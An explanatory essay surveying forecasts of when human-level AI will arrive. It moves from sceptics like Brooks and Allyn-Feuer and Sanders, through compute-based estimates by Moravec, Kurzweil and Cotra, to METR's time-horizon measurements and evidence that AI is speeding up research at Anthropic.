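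The more serious problem with Allen and Greaves's argument is the premise that engineers must understand cognition before they can build intelligent machines. Engineers have since built systems that write, translate and program without an agreed theory of how people do these things. The complexity brake may therefore be slowing neuroscience severely without slowing AI very much. Anyone who expects a long wait has to argue instead that progress through training will slow for its own reasons, for example because each improvement requires far more resources than the last.

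### No single key

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has argued for patience for nearly forty years. In *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, Brooks (1988) wrote that every new technique persuades people that someone has found the key to intelligence, but he doubted that there was one. He thought intelligence was a huge collection of simpler processes that researchers would have to work out one at a time, each with a burst of excitement and a more modest success. If he is right, solving one process does little to solve the next, and the time each one takes adds to the total.

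Brooks republished the column in 2025 with a commentary. He noticed that two predictions he had once held up as examples of hype had largely come true, though decades later than their authors expected. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley had imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and machines now do the first two jobs. In 1962 the Stanford engineer Bernard Widrow had proposed a computer that people would teach in their own language instead of programming. Brooks concedes that he exaggerated Widrow's claim in 1988, but he still thinks both predictions were unjustified at the time. He estimates that a ten-cent chip now multiplies 100,000 times faster than the large computers of Berkeley's day, and that machine translation runs on hardware another million times faster. Widrow's machine had 102 adjustable weights, a quarter of which did not work, mainly because of bad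 soldering. He planned 1,500 for its successor, and modern language models have more than a billion times that many.

The same column also provides evidence against Brooks. In 1988 he described neural networks as the latest fashion, already on their second time around, and warned that they could not be expected to solve the world's problems. They now underlie almost every leading AI system. Transcribing speech, translating and writing programs looked like problems that researchers would have to solve separately, yet much the same kind of network learned to do all three. The approach may not work for everything, and robots' hands may well need something else, but it is much more general than Brooks expected.

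In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks gave another reason for caution: people infer a machine's competence from its performance on a task, as they would a person's. Someone who can label a photograph "people playing frisbee in the park" can also answer questions such as roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is edible. Image-labelling programs of the time could not. Language models now answer such questions easily, but the warning still applies wherever a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

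His other reason is that exponential growth stops. The largest iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. At that rate, a music player would have held about 40,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone that year held 256, because few customers wanted to carry more.

Brooks also published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He expected a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog in 2048. He labelled a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does "not in my lifetime", by which he meant beyond 2050. When the writer Martin Ford asked leading researchers that year for the date by which AGI would be 50% likely, Brooks gave the latest answer, 2200, and Kurzweil gave the earliest, 2029.

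### Four fallacies

Mitchell, who had given Hanson his 5%, later tried to explain why AI researchers so often expect success too soon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, identifies four assumptions that lead to overconfidence:

- **Narrow intelligence is a step towards general intelligence.** People treat each success in one domain as progress along a road that leads to human-level AI. She borrows a comparison from the Dreyfus brothers: the first monkey to climb a tree was not making progress towards landing on the moon.
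- **What is easy for people is easy for machines.** The reverse is often true. Computers beat chess champions long before a robot could tidy a room, because evolution had millions of years to make seeing and moving feel effortless.
- **Names describe abilities.** When researchers say that a program "reads" a text, as *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop that Mitchell opened, points out, people readily assume that it does something close to what human readers do.
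- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** If thinking depends on having a body, as Hubert Dreyfus also argued, then a disembodied program may never acquire common sense, however much computing power it has.

The second point has held up best. A mathematician and a language model proved the Riemann Hypothesis in a year when no robot could do an electrician's job. The first point has held up worst, because a network trained to predict text learned to translate, program and solve mathematical problems without a separate project for each. Skill in one domain does sometimes bring skill in others. Mitchell names self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and driverless taxis are now in service, but housekeeping robots have still not arrived.

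Mitchell criticizes the confidence of forecasters but does not predict when AGI will arrive. A person could avoid all four fallacies she describes and expect AGI in 2035 or in 2200.

### Ten things that have to go right

The most detailed numerical case for a long wait is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour, including a robot body where the work needs one. Companies must also have deployed it at scale. A machine as clever as any human would not qualify if it were too expensive or could do only desk work.

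"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten conditions and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. It also gives rougher estimates for 2100.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | no longer an obstacle |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
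| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them together** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

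The second condition is included because people take years to learn many skills, and an AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn everything by 2043. Chess programs can play millions of games against themselves overnight, but a driving program has to learn partly by driving in the real world, which is slow and expensive.

The running-cost condition is the least likely to be met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in fifteen years, so software would have to close the rest of the gap by using much less computation than the brain does. They are very unsure how much computation AGI will need, and give an 80% chance that it will be between one ten-thousandth of the brain's figure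 and 10,000 times that figure. Many other published estimates of the brain's computation are thousands of times lower, and using one of them would close most of the gap without any improvement in hardware.

The final probability is very sensitive to small changes in the ten estimates. The estimates for 2043 have a geometric mean of about 0.58, and ten factors of 0.58 multiply to 0.4%. Ten factors of 0.8 give 11%, and ten of 0.9 give 35%. Few people could say with confidence whether a particular condition deserves 80% or 90%, but choosing 90% instead of 80% for all ten triples the result.

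Critics call this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves discuss a well-known case. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

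The first five conditions in the table may depend on one another in a similar way. Better algorithms would also make AI cheaper to run and robots easier to control, and a booming AI industry would build more chip factories and power stations. For readers who think some conditions would be met or missed together, the essay suggests keeping the probability of the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. Doing this for all five leaves 16%. The chance of avoiding all five possible derailments is 38%, so the total comes to about 6%, fifteen times the published figure.

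Some of the derailment probabilities also look too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give war a 30% chance of stopping progress, largely because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. But that estimate is conditional on a massive expansion of chip production, much of which would presumably happen outside Taiwan. Sanders acknowledged that the estimate might be too closely tied to where factories were in 2023.

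The chain also includes five events that could derail AI but none that could speed it up, such as an arms race between governments, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI that solves the remaining scientific problems. One critic gave each of these three a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have come later, which raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 14%. Even a 1% chance for each raises it to about 3%. Sanders replied that the essay had not given such scenarios an explicit probability, and that it was reasonable to do so and arrive at a much higher number.

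Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer the general charge, however. They say they chose broad conditions that do not depend on any particular design, and that their only strong technical commitment is that AGI will run on semiconductor chips. They also say they did adjust each estimate for success at the earlier steps. For example, they assume much faster factory construction than they would otherwise expect, but also a greater risk of regulation and war, since governments would react to machines that threatened jobs and national security. They offer the 41% for 2100 as proof that the method doesn't always produce a tiny number.

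The 2100 figure shows that multiplying probabilities need not give a low result, but not that the inputs for 2043 are right, which is what the critics dispute. It is also more relevant to a very long wait than the headline figure is, since it leaves a 59% chance that transformative AGI comes after 2100 or never. For the years in between, Sanders roughly guessed 3% by 2053. He pictures an S-curve, with little chance of success in the first twenty years and a better one over the following decades. After that, the chance declines each year, because a long failure would suggest that some ingredient was missing and hard to find.

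Much also depends on how far AI can speed up its own development. The essay argues from precedent that the effect will be gradual. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers help engineers design better chips, but neither led to explosive growth. Sanders adds that if AI research depends equally on labour and on capital such as computers, even a fourfold boost to labour may not change much. Under the formula economists usually use, four times the labour with the same capital yields twice the output. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already about a doubling, though only on well-defined tasks, whereas Sanders was imagining what would happen once human-level AGI existed.

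Some of the essay's other evidence has also weakened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that informed investors could not be expecting transformative AGI soon, because they valued Anthropic at only about $4 billion in early 2023. By September 2025 investors valued it at $183 billion. That is still far below the $10 trillion that the essay calculates for a company with a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of AGI's value, but the large increase counts against their argument. The essay also cited GPT-4's lack of much ability to plan or reflect, but since 2024 developers have trained models specifically to reason at length before they answer. The estimates for robots and physical work have needed much less revision.

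### Who has moved

A decade ago, many AI researchers expected a long wait. According to Timelines Wiki, Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the main American AI society in 2016, and two thirds of the 80 who replied put superintelligence more than 25 years away, while another quarter said it would never arrive. McCarthy died in 2011 and Allen in 2018, so neither saw what large language models could do.

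Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has most clearly changed his mind. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. Hanson has moved much less. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he still doubted that human-level AI would come before falling birth rates shrank the world economy and stifled innovation. In his 2025 commentary, Brooks likewise treats generative AI and humanoid robots as the latest two waves of hype.

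Other sceptics no longer expect a long wait, but they doubt the shortest forecasts. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and transform the world at once. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments now show, at most, that progress will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect, and he no longer sees a good case that the enthusiasts are wrong about where AI is heading.

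## The view that computing power sets the date, around the middle of this century

Hans Moravec studied under John McCarthy at Stanford and came to disagree with him about what AI was missing. McCarthy thought computers were already fast enough and researchers lacked ideas. In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer judge distances by comparing two images, as a pair of eyes does, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. He reasoned that if it couldn't keep up with vision, it couldn't do the work of a whole nervous system.

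Moravec and the forecasters who followed him therefore tried to date human-level AI in three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to match a human brain.
2. Plot how much computing power a fixed sum of money has bought over the years, and extend the line.
3. Read off the year in which the line reaches the brain's level.

Forecasting the date from computing power doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence or guess when someone will have the missing idea. Moravec found that the price of transistors had fallen a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, even a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only five years.

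Moravec blamed the broken promises of the 1960s on slow computers, whereas McCarthy blamed missing ideas. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), AI researchers' computers ran at about a million operations a second from the 1950s until about 1990, becoming much cheaper but hardly any faster. Once workstations reached 100 million operations a second in the mid-1990s, robots began to do things like driving long distances. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec concedes that McCarthy's view can seem plausible for reasoning but calls it preposterous for sensing, because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm any computer of the time.

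### From the retina to the brain

Moravec first compared the brain's switching operations with those in computer circuits and arrived at about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of the new single-chip computers and reach that figure in about ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he still suggested that machines might equal people by the next decade, but nobody funded an AI project on the scale of Apollo.

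For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started instead from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job of detecting edges and movement. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to do the retina's work, and about 10,000 times as many, or 10¹³, to do the whole brain's. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by about 2010 and, as he later recalled, a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030.

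Ten years later Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out a revised calculation:

- The retina sends a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so a full set takes 100 million.
- The retina produces about ten sets a second, which makes a billion instructions a second.
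- The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so it is worth about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec had previously scaled up by the number of neurons, but switched to volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small. The same chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would lower the answer to 10¹². The two methods differ by a factor of a hundred, or ten years at the rate Moravec had measured for transistors. But in the 1990s computing had become cheaper faster than he expected, so even with the larger figure he could predict a $1,000 computer equal to the brain by about 2030. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) put cheap machines of this kind in the 2020s.

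In the same paper, Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of an ordinary computer with one thirtieth of that power, and Garry Kasparov played almost as well as Deep Blue. Moravec thought it plausible that a great player could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to something as unnatural as chess. The check is weak because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

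Moravec's estimate works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, and he acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating how much computing very efficient programs would need to do the work of groups of thousands of neurons. Such programs existed for the retina, but nobody had written them for most of the brain. So the method doesn't really avoid the problem of missing ideas, because it assumes that someone will have written the software by the time the hardware is cheap. Moravec left some time for this. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots about as clever as lizards by 2010 and robots with human intellect by 2040, roughly a decade after the $1,000 computer.

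### Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA conference in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, but thought superhuman intelligence might also come from computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biological enhancement of the brain, rather than from AI.

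Ray Kurzweil has published more dates than anyone else in this group, and his hardware forecasts have fared differently from his forecasts about intelligence. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he extrapolated the improvement of chess programs and expected a computer to be world champion by 2000. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. He did not expect a computer before about 2020 to pass the Turing test, which requires holding a typed conversation that judges can't tell from a person's.

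In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a computer costing a few thousand dollars to match it by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with the fastest Apple iMac Pro, which cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations a second. That is about 1,800 times too slow. Graphics cards offered a good deal more computing power for the money, but not enough to meet the forecast.

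In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. Japan's K computer reached it in 2011, but no personal computer had come close by 2020. The supercomputer forecast depended much less on the price of computing, because a government can buy a faster supercomputer by spending more. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. He dates the "singularity" to 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created in a year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

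People who grade Kurzweil's record disagree widely. In 2010 he marked 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong marked the 1999 book's predictions for the same year and found them about evenly split between right and wrong. Some of the gap comes from how the predictions were marked. According to a discussion in *Assessing Kurzweil*, Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions at different places, and a sentence like "computers are embedded in furniture" could mean all computers, most of them, or a few.

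Armstrong split the book's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated them. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". All the volunteers agreed that five predictions had failed, most of them about virtual reality so convincing that people would prefer it to meeting in person. Two other failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, briefly came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

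These marks are poor evidence about machine intelligence because so many of the statements concern displays, phones and schools. On AI itself, Kurzweil expected most computation in 2019 to go into neural networks and genetic algorithms. He was wrong about genetic algorithms, but few people in 1999 thought neural networks would be nearly that important.

Muehlhauser describes the futurists who took up AI forecasting in the 1990s as a tight-knit group, so the similar dates in these forecasts should not count as independent evidence.

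### From running a brain to training one

Moravec recognised in 1998 that a computer as fast as an adult brain would still have to learn what the adult knows. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, to learn from big collections of examples and then copy the results into each robot. AI companies now do much the same when they train a model in a data centre and let millions of people use copies of it. But Moravec's dates were for a computer that could run a mind, and training a mind takes far more computation than running it.

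In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on training instead. She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford it. The first step was to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. Her colleague Carlsmith had consulted more than 30 experts about this for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, which is ten times Moravec's later figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's in 1999.

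It is much less clear what in biology corresponds to training. Cotra used six candidates, which she called anchors and which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes in a guide to her report:

- **Lifetime:** all the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. That is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's rate it comes to 10²⁴ operations.
- **Evolution:** all the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations.
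- **Genome:** the training needed by a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- **Neural network (three versions):** the training needed by a model that computes about as fast as a brain and learns from as much data as real neural networks of that size would need. The versions differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it, with a short, a medium and a long "horizon".

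For the neural-network anchors, the total computation is the number of operations per second of experience, times the number of seconds in each lesson, times the number of lessons. Training with hour-long lessons therefore takes 3,600 times as much computation as training with the same number of one-second lessons. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected the price of computing, how much companies would spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) summarises the result as a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

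Two years later Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. She now thought that AI able to do most of the work of AI research would count as transformative, because it would soon produce AI able to do the rest. She also thought that AI could learn programming from short training tasks, which made the anchors that required less computing power more likely.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that she was nearly right about spending and the price of chips. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they actually became about three times as efficient each year. She had relied mainly on a study of how much less computing power newer networks needed to match the 2012 winner on ImageNet. That task was easy by 2019,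 and researchers improve faster on harder ones. She then reduced the rate further to be cautious. She had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

Together, Cotra's assumptions made AI training 3.6 times more effective each year, while the observed figure was 10.7. Alexander puts the required increase at about twelve factors of ten, which at constant rates would take about 22 years at the slower pace and less than 12 at the faster one. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, the result became 2030. The newer date uses better data on growth, but it depends just as much as the old one on how much computation is required, which nobody has measured.

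### Does the brain tell us the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks these comparisons with biology tell us almost nothing. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines arguing with Moravec in 1988 and says the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but nothing for the other two. Because knowledge only grows, the computing power required falls every year, but nobody knows where it started or how fast it is falling.

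Yudkowsky points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy too differently for that. He argues that they also use computation very differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it. He says the method misled him too, when at nineteen he forecast superhuman AI for 2020.

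Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had explained the method for general readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. He replied that it gives a rough upper limit on the date. If training a brain-sized network on an enormous amount of data would work, somebody will probably have done it, or found a cheaper way, by the time it is affordable. He also thought Moravec had done rather well, because most people in 1988 didn't expect anything like human-level AI for the foreseeable future, and a guess of 2010 to 2020 may turn out to be much closer than that.

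Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the computation-heavy method works. He suspected that GPT-type networks would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Later GPT models have gone far beyond it, so the upper limit looks more credible now than it did in 2021, but the gains did not come from size alone. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) points out that earlier models in the series used about a hundred times the training computation of their predecessors, while GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer before answering, which Cotra's forecasting model did not include. Alexander considers this change too small to explain her error.

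The same critic explains why averaging six anchors doesn't make up for not understanding any of them. If someone multiplies five guesses and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five, which is good enough for many purposes. But if one of the guesses has no connection with what is being estimated, the others can't correct for it. More than 90% of the evolution anchor is computation by nematode worms, and it is hard to see what their nervous systems have to do with how much computation it takes to train an AI.

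At the low end, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training, some twenty times the basic lifetime figure, and was nowhere near able to do most people's jobs. With the methods of 2023, then, matching the computation a brain does in a lifetime was not enough. The brain is therefore a very rough guide to the minimum needed, and Karnofsky's upper limit is more useful. That limit gives little support to anyone expecting a very long wait, because it can only make late dates less likely.

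Newer forecasts have largely stopped using the human brain as a benchmark. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still extrapolates computing power, but it estimates how much is required from the length of the programming tasks models can already complete. This replaces a guess about biology with a measured trend, though forecasters still have to decide what task length is sufficient.

### What the hardware brought

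Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. Several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, six years earlier than he had forecast. In November 2020 Microsoft began selling the Xbox Series X, a $499 game console that does about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations a second. His larger figure, 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000, is due around 2030, and in 2025 a graphics card with a list price of $1,999 reached that speed.

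These comparisons are rough. Moravec counted ordinary computer instructions, such as adding two numbers or storing a result in memory. Modern chips are rated in FLOP, which are sums with decimal numbers, and they reach their advertised speed only when they can do thousands of similar sums at once. Memory has also lagged far behind. Moravec thought matching the brain would take 100 million megabytes, one byte for each connection between neurons, and the console has about 16,000 megabytes.

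No console has become as intelligent as a person. At full speed, this one would need more than 250 years to do the 10²³ or so operations that went into training GPT-3. But cheap computing did make neural networks much more useful. Researchers had known the basic techniques since the 1980s, and graphics chips later made it practical to train large networks on a great deal of data. McCarthy was wrong to think that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, at least for the methods that eventually succeeded.

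Moravec's forecasts about robots have been much less accurate than his forecasts about computers. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he estimated that imitating a rat's brain would take about 50 billion instructions a second. By that estimate, the console has the computing power of about 240 rat brains, yet no robot can find its way around an unfamiliar building, look for food and keep out of danger as well as one rat can. Moravec had warned that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning, but he still expected faster computers to bring lizard-like robots by 2010.

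## The view that it is only years away

Forecasters who expect machines to overtake people within a few years usually start from the work that AI models can already do and how fast it is expanding, rather than from the brain. That work includes AI research, so they also expect models to take over more and more of their own development. Some AI companies agree. Anthropic predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027, though Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this unlikely. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

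### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR works it out as follows:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records or estimates how long skilled people take over each.
2. It has a model attempt each task several times.
3. It fits a curve to the results, with the model's success rate falling as the human time rises.
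4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

A model with a four-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours. But it can't necessarily do every four-hour job, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and don't require knowing a company's history or a colleague's habits.

| Released | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
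| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |

METR has changed its set of tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In January 2026 it calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates of the doubling time by other groups were about four months.

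A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, nearly four doublings beyond Opus 4.6's horizon. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it will reach a month in January 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, it will reach a month in early 2028 and a full year of work around the start of 2030. So the argument for a short wait doesn't depend much on which doubling time is right. Anyone who expects a long wait has to argue that the trend will break or that the horizon measures the wrong thing.

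There are good reasons to doubt the 50% horizon as a measure. Few employers would want an assistant who fails half the time, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's 80% horizon was no better than that of older models. But the 80% horizon has since risen too. It is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so it is roughly a year behind if both double every four months. Naam's figures for research tasks inside Google and OpenAI are lower still, and are probably a better guide to research than METR's tidier tasks.

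METR has also been running out of long tasks. Most of the original ones take people eight hours or less, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so METR began building longer ones. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve METR chose to fit. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected its method and got 12. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its existing tasks. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up later in 2026.

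Even with a perfect measurement of time horizons, forecasters would have to guess how long a horizon a model needs to replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that they don't know what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. All three work at the AI Futures Project, which used to base its forecasts on time horizons. In August 2026 they switched to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the part above 1. If that part doubles at a steady rate, an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

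### How AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement is more likely to begin with ordinary research work than with a machine designing a better machine, as I. J. Good imagined. Researchers think of a change to a model's training, write the code, run an experiment on many chips, interpret the results and keep what works. A model that does some of these steps lets a company find more improvements in a year, and the next model can then do more of the steps. Some writers reserve the term for AI that designs its successor without any human help, which hasn't happened yet.

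Whether the process keeps speeding up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AIs do all the research, and each time they become twice as capable they get twice as much done in a month. If each doubling of capability requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes three quarters as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7, and the total never passes 48 months, however many doublings there are. This is the simplest form of an intelligence explosion. But if each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AIs are doing all the research.

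Experiments also need chips, and better researchers don't automatically have more of them. Under the formula that Sanders used, in which labour and capital count equally, doubling the labour raises output by only 41%. If research gets 1.5 times harder with each doubling, each doubling takes slightly longer than the one before, and there is no explosion. Whether progress accelerates or fades therefore depends on small differences in numbers that nobody has measured well.

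Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he writes that the process could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute" or "go vertical". He gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He expects a delay before AI actually does even half of those jobs, and gives a 50% chance that it will last less than ten years.

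### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important new evidence about self-improvement comes from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material available to them included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of how much more efficient Anthropic's methods had become, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

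METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. It found that the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A point on the index has no natural meaning, so the faster rise doesn't imply that the models became twice as useful or intelligent.

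An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. The newer result depends heavily on a few models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress.

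METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute any faster than before. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a far larger effect, saying that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

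In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely.

Counting code is another way to estimate the effect. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

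Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and cannot use more code without doing more of everything else. Even if coding took no time, she could at most double her output, and she would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code must therefore mean that researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or that much of the extra code is less useful. As an example of the second, someone who replied to Kwa said that AI let their team test product ideas much faster, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

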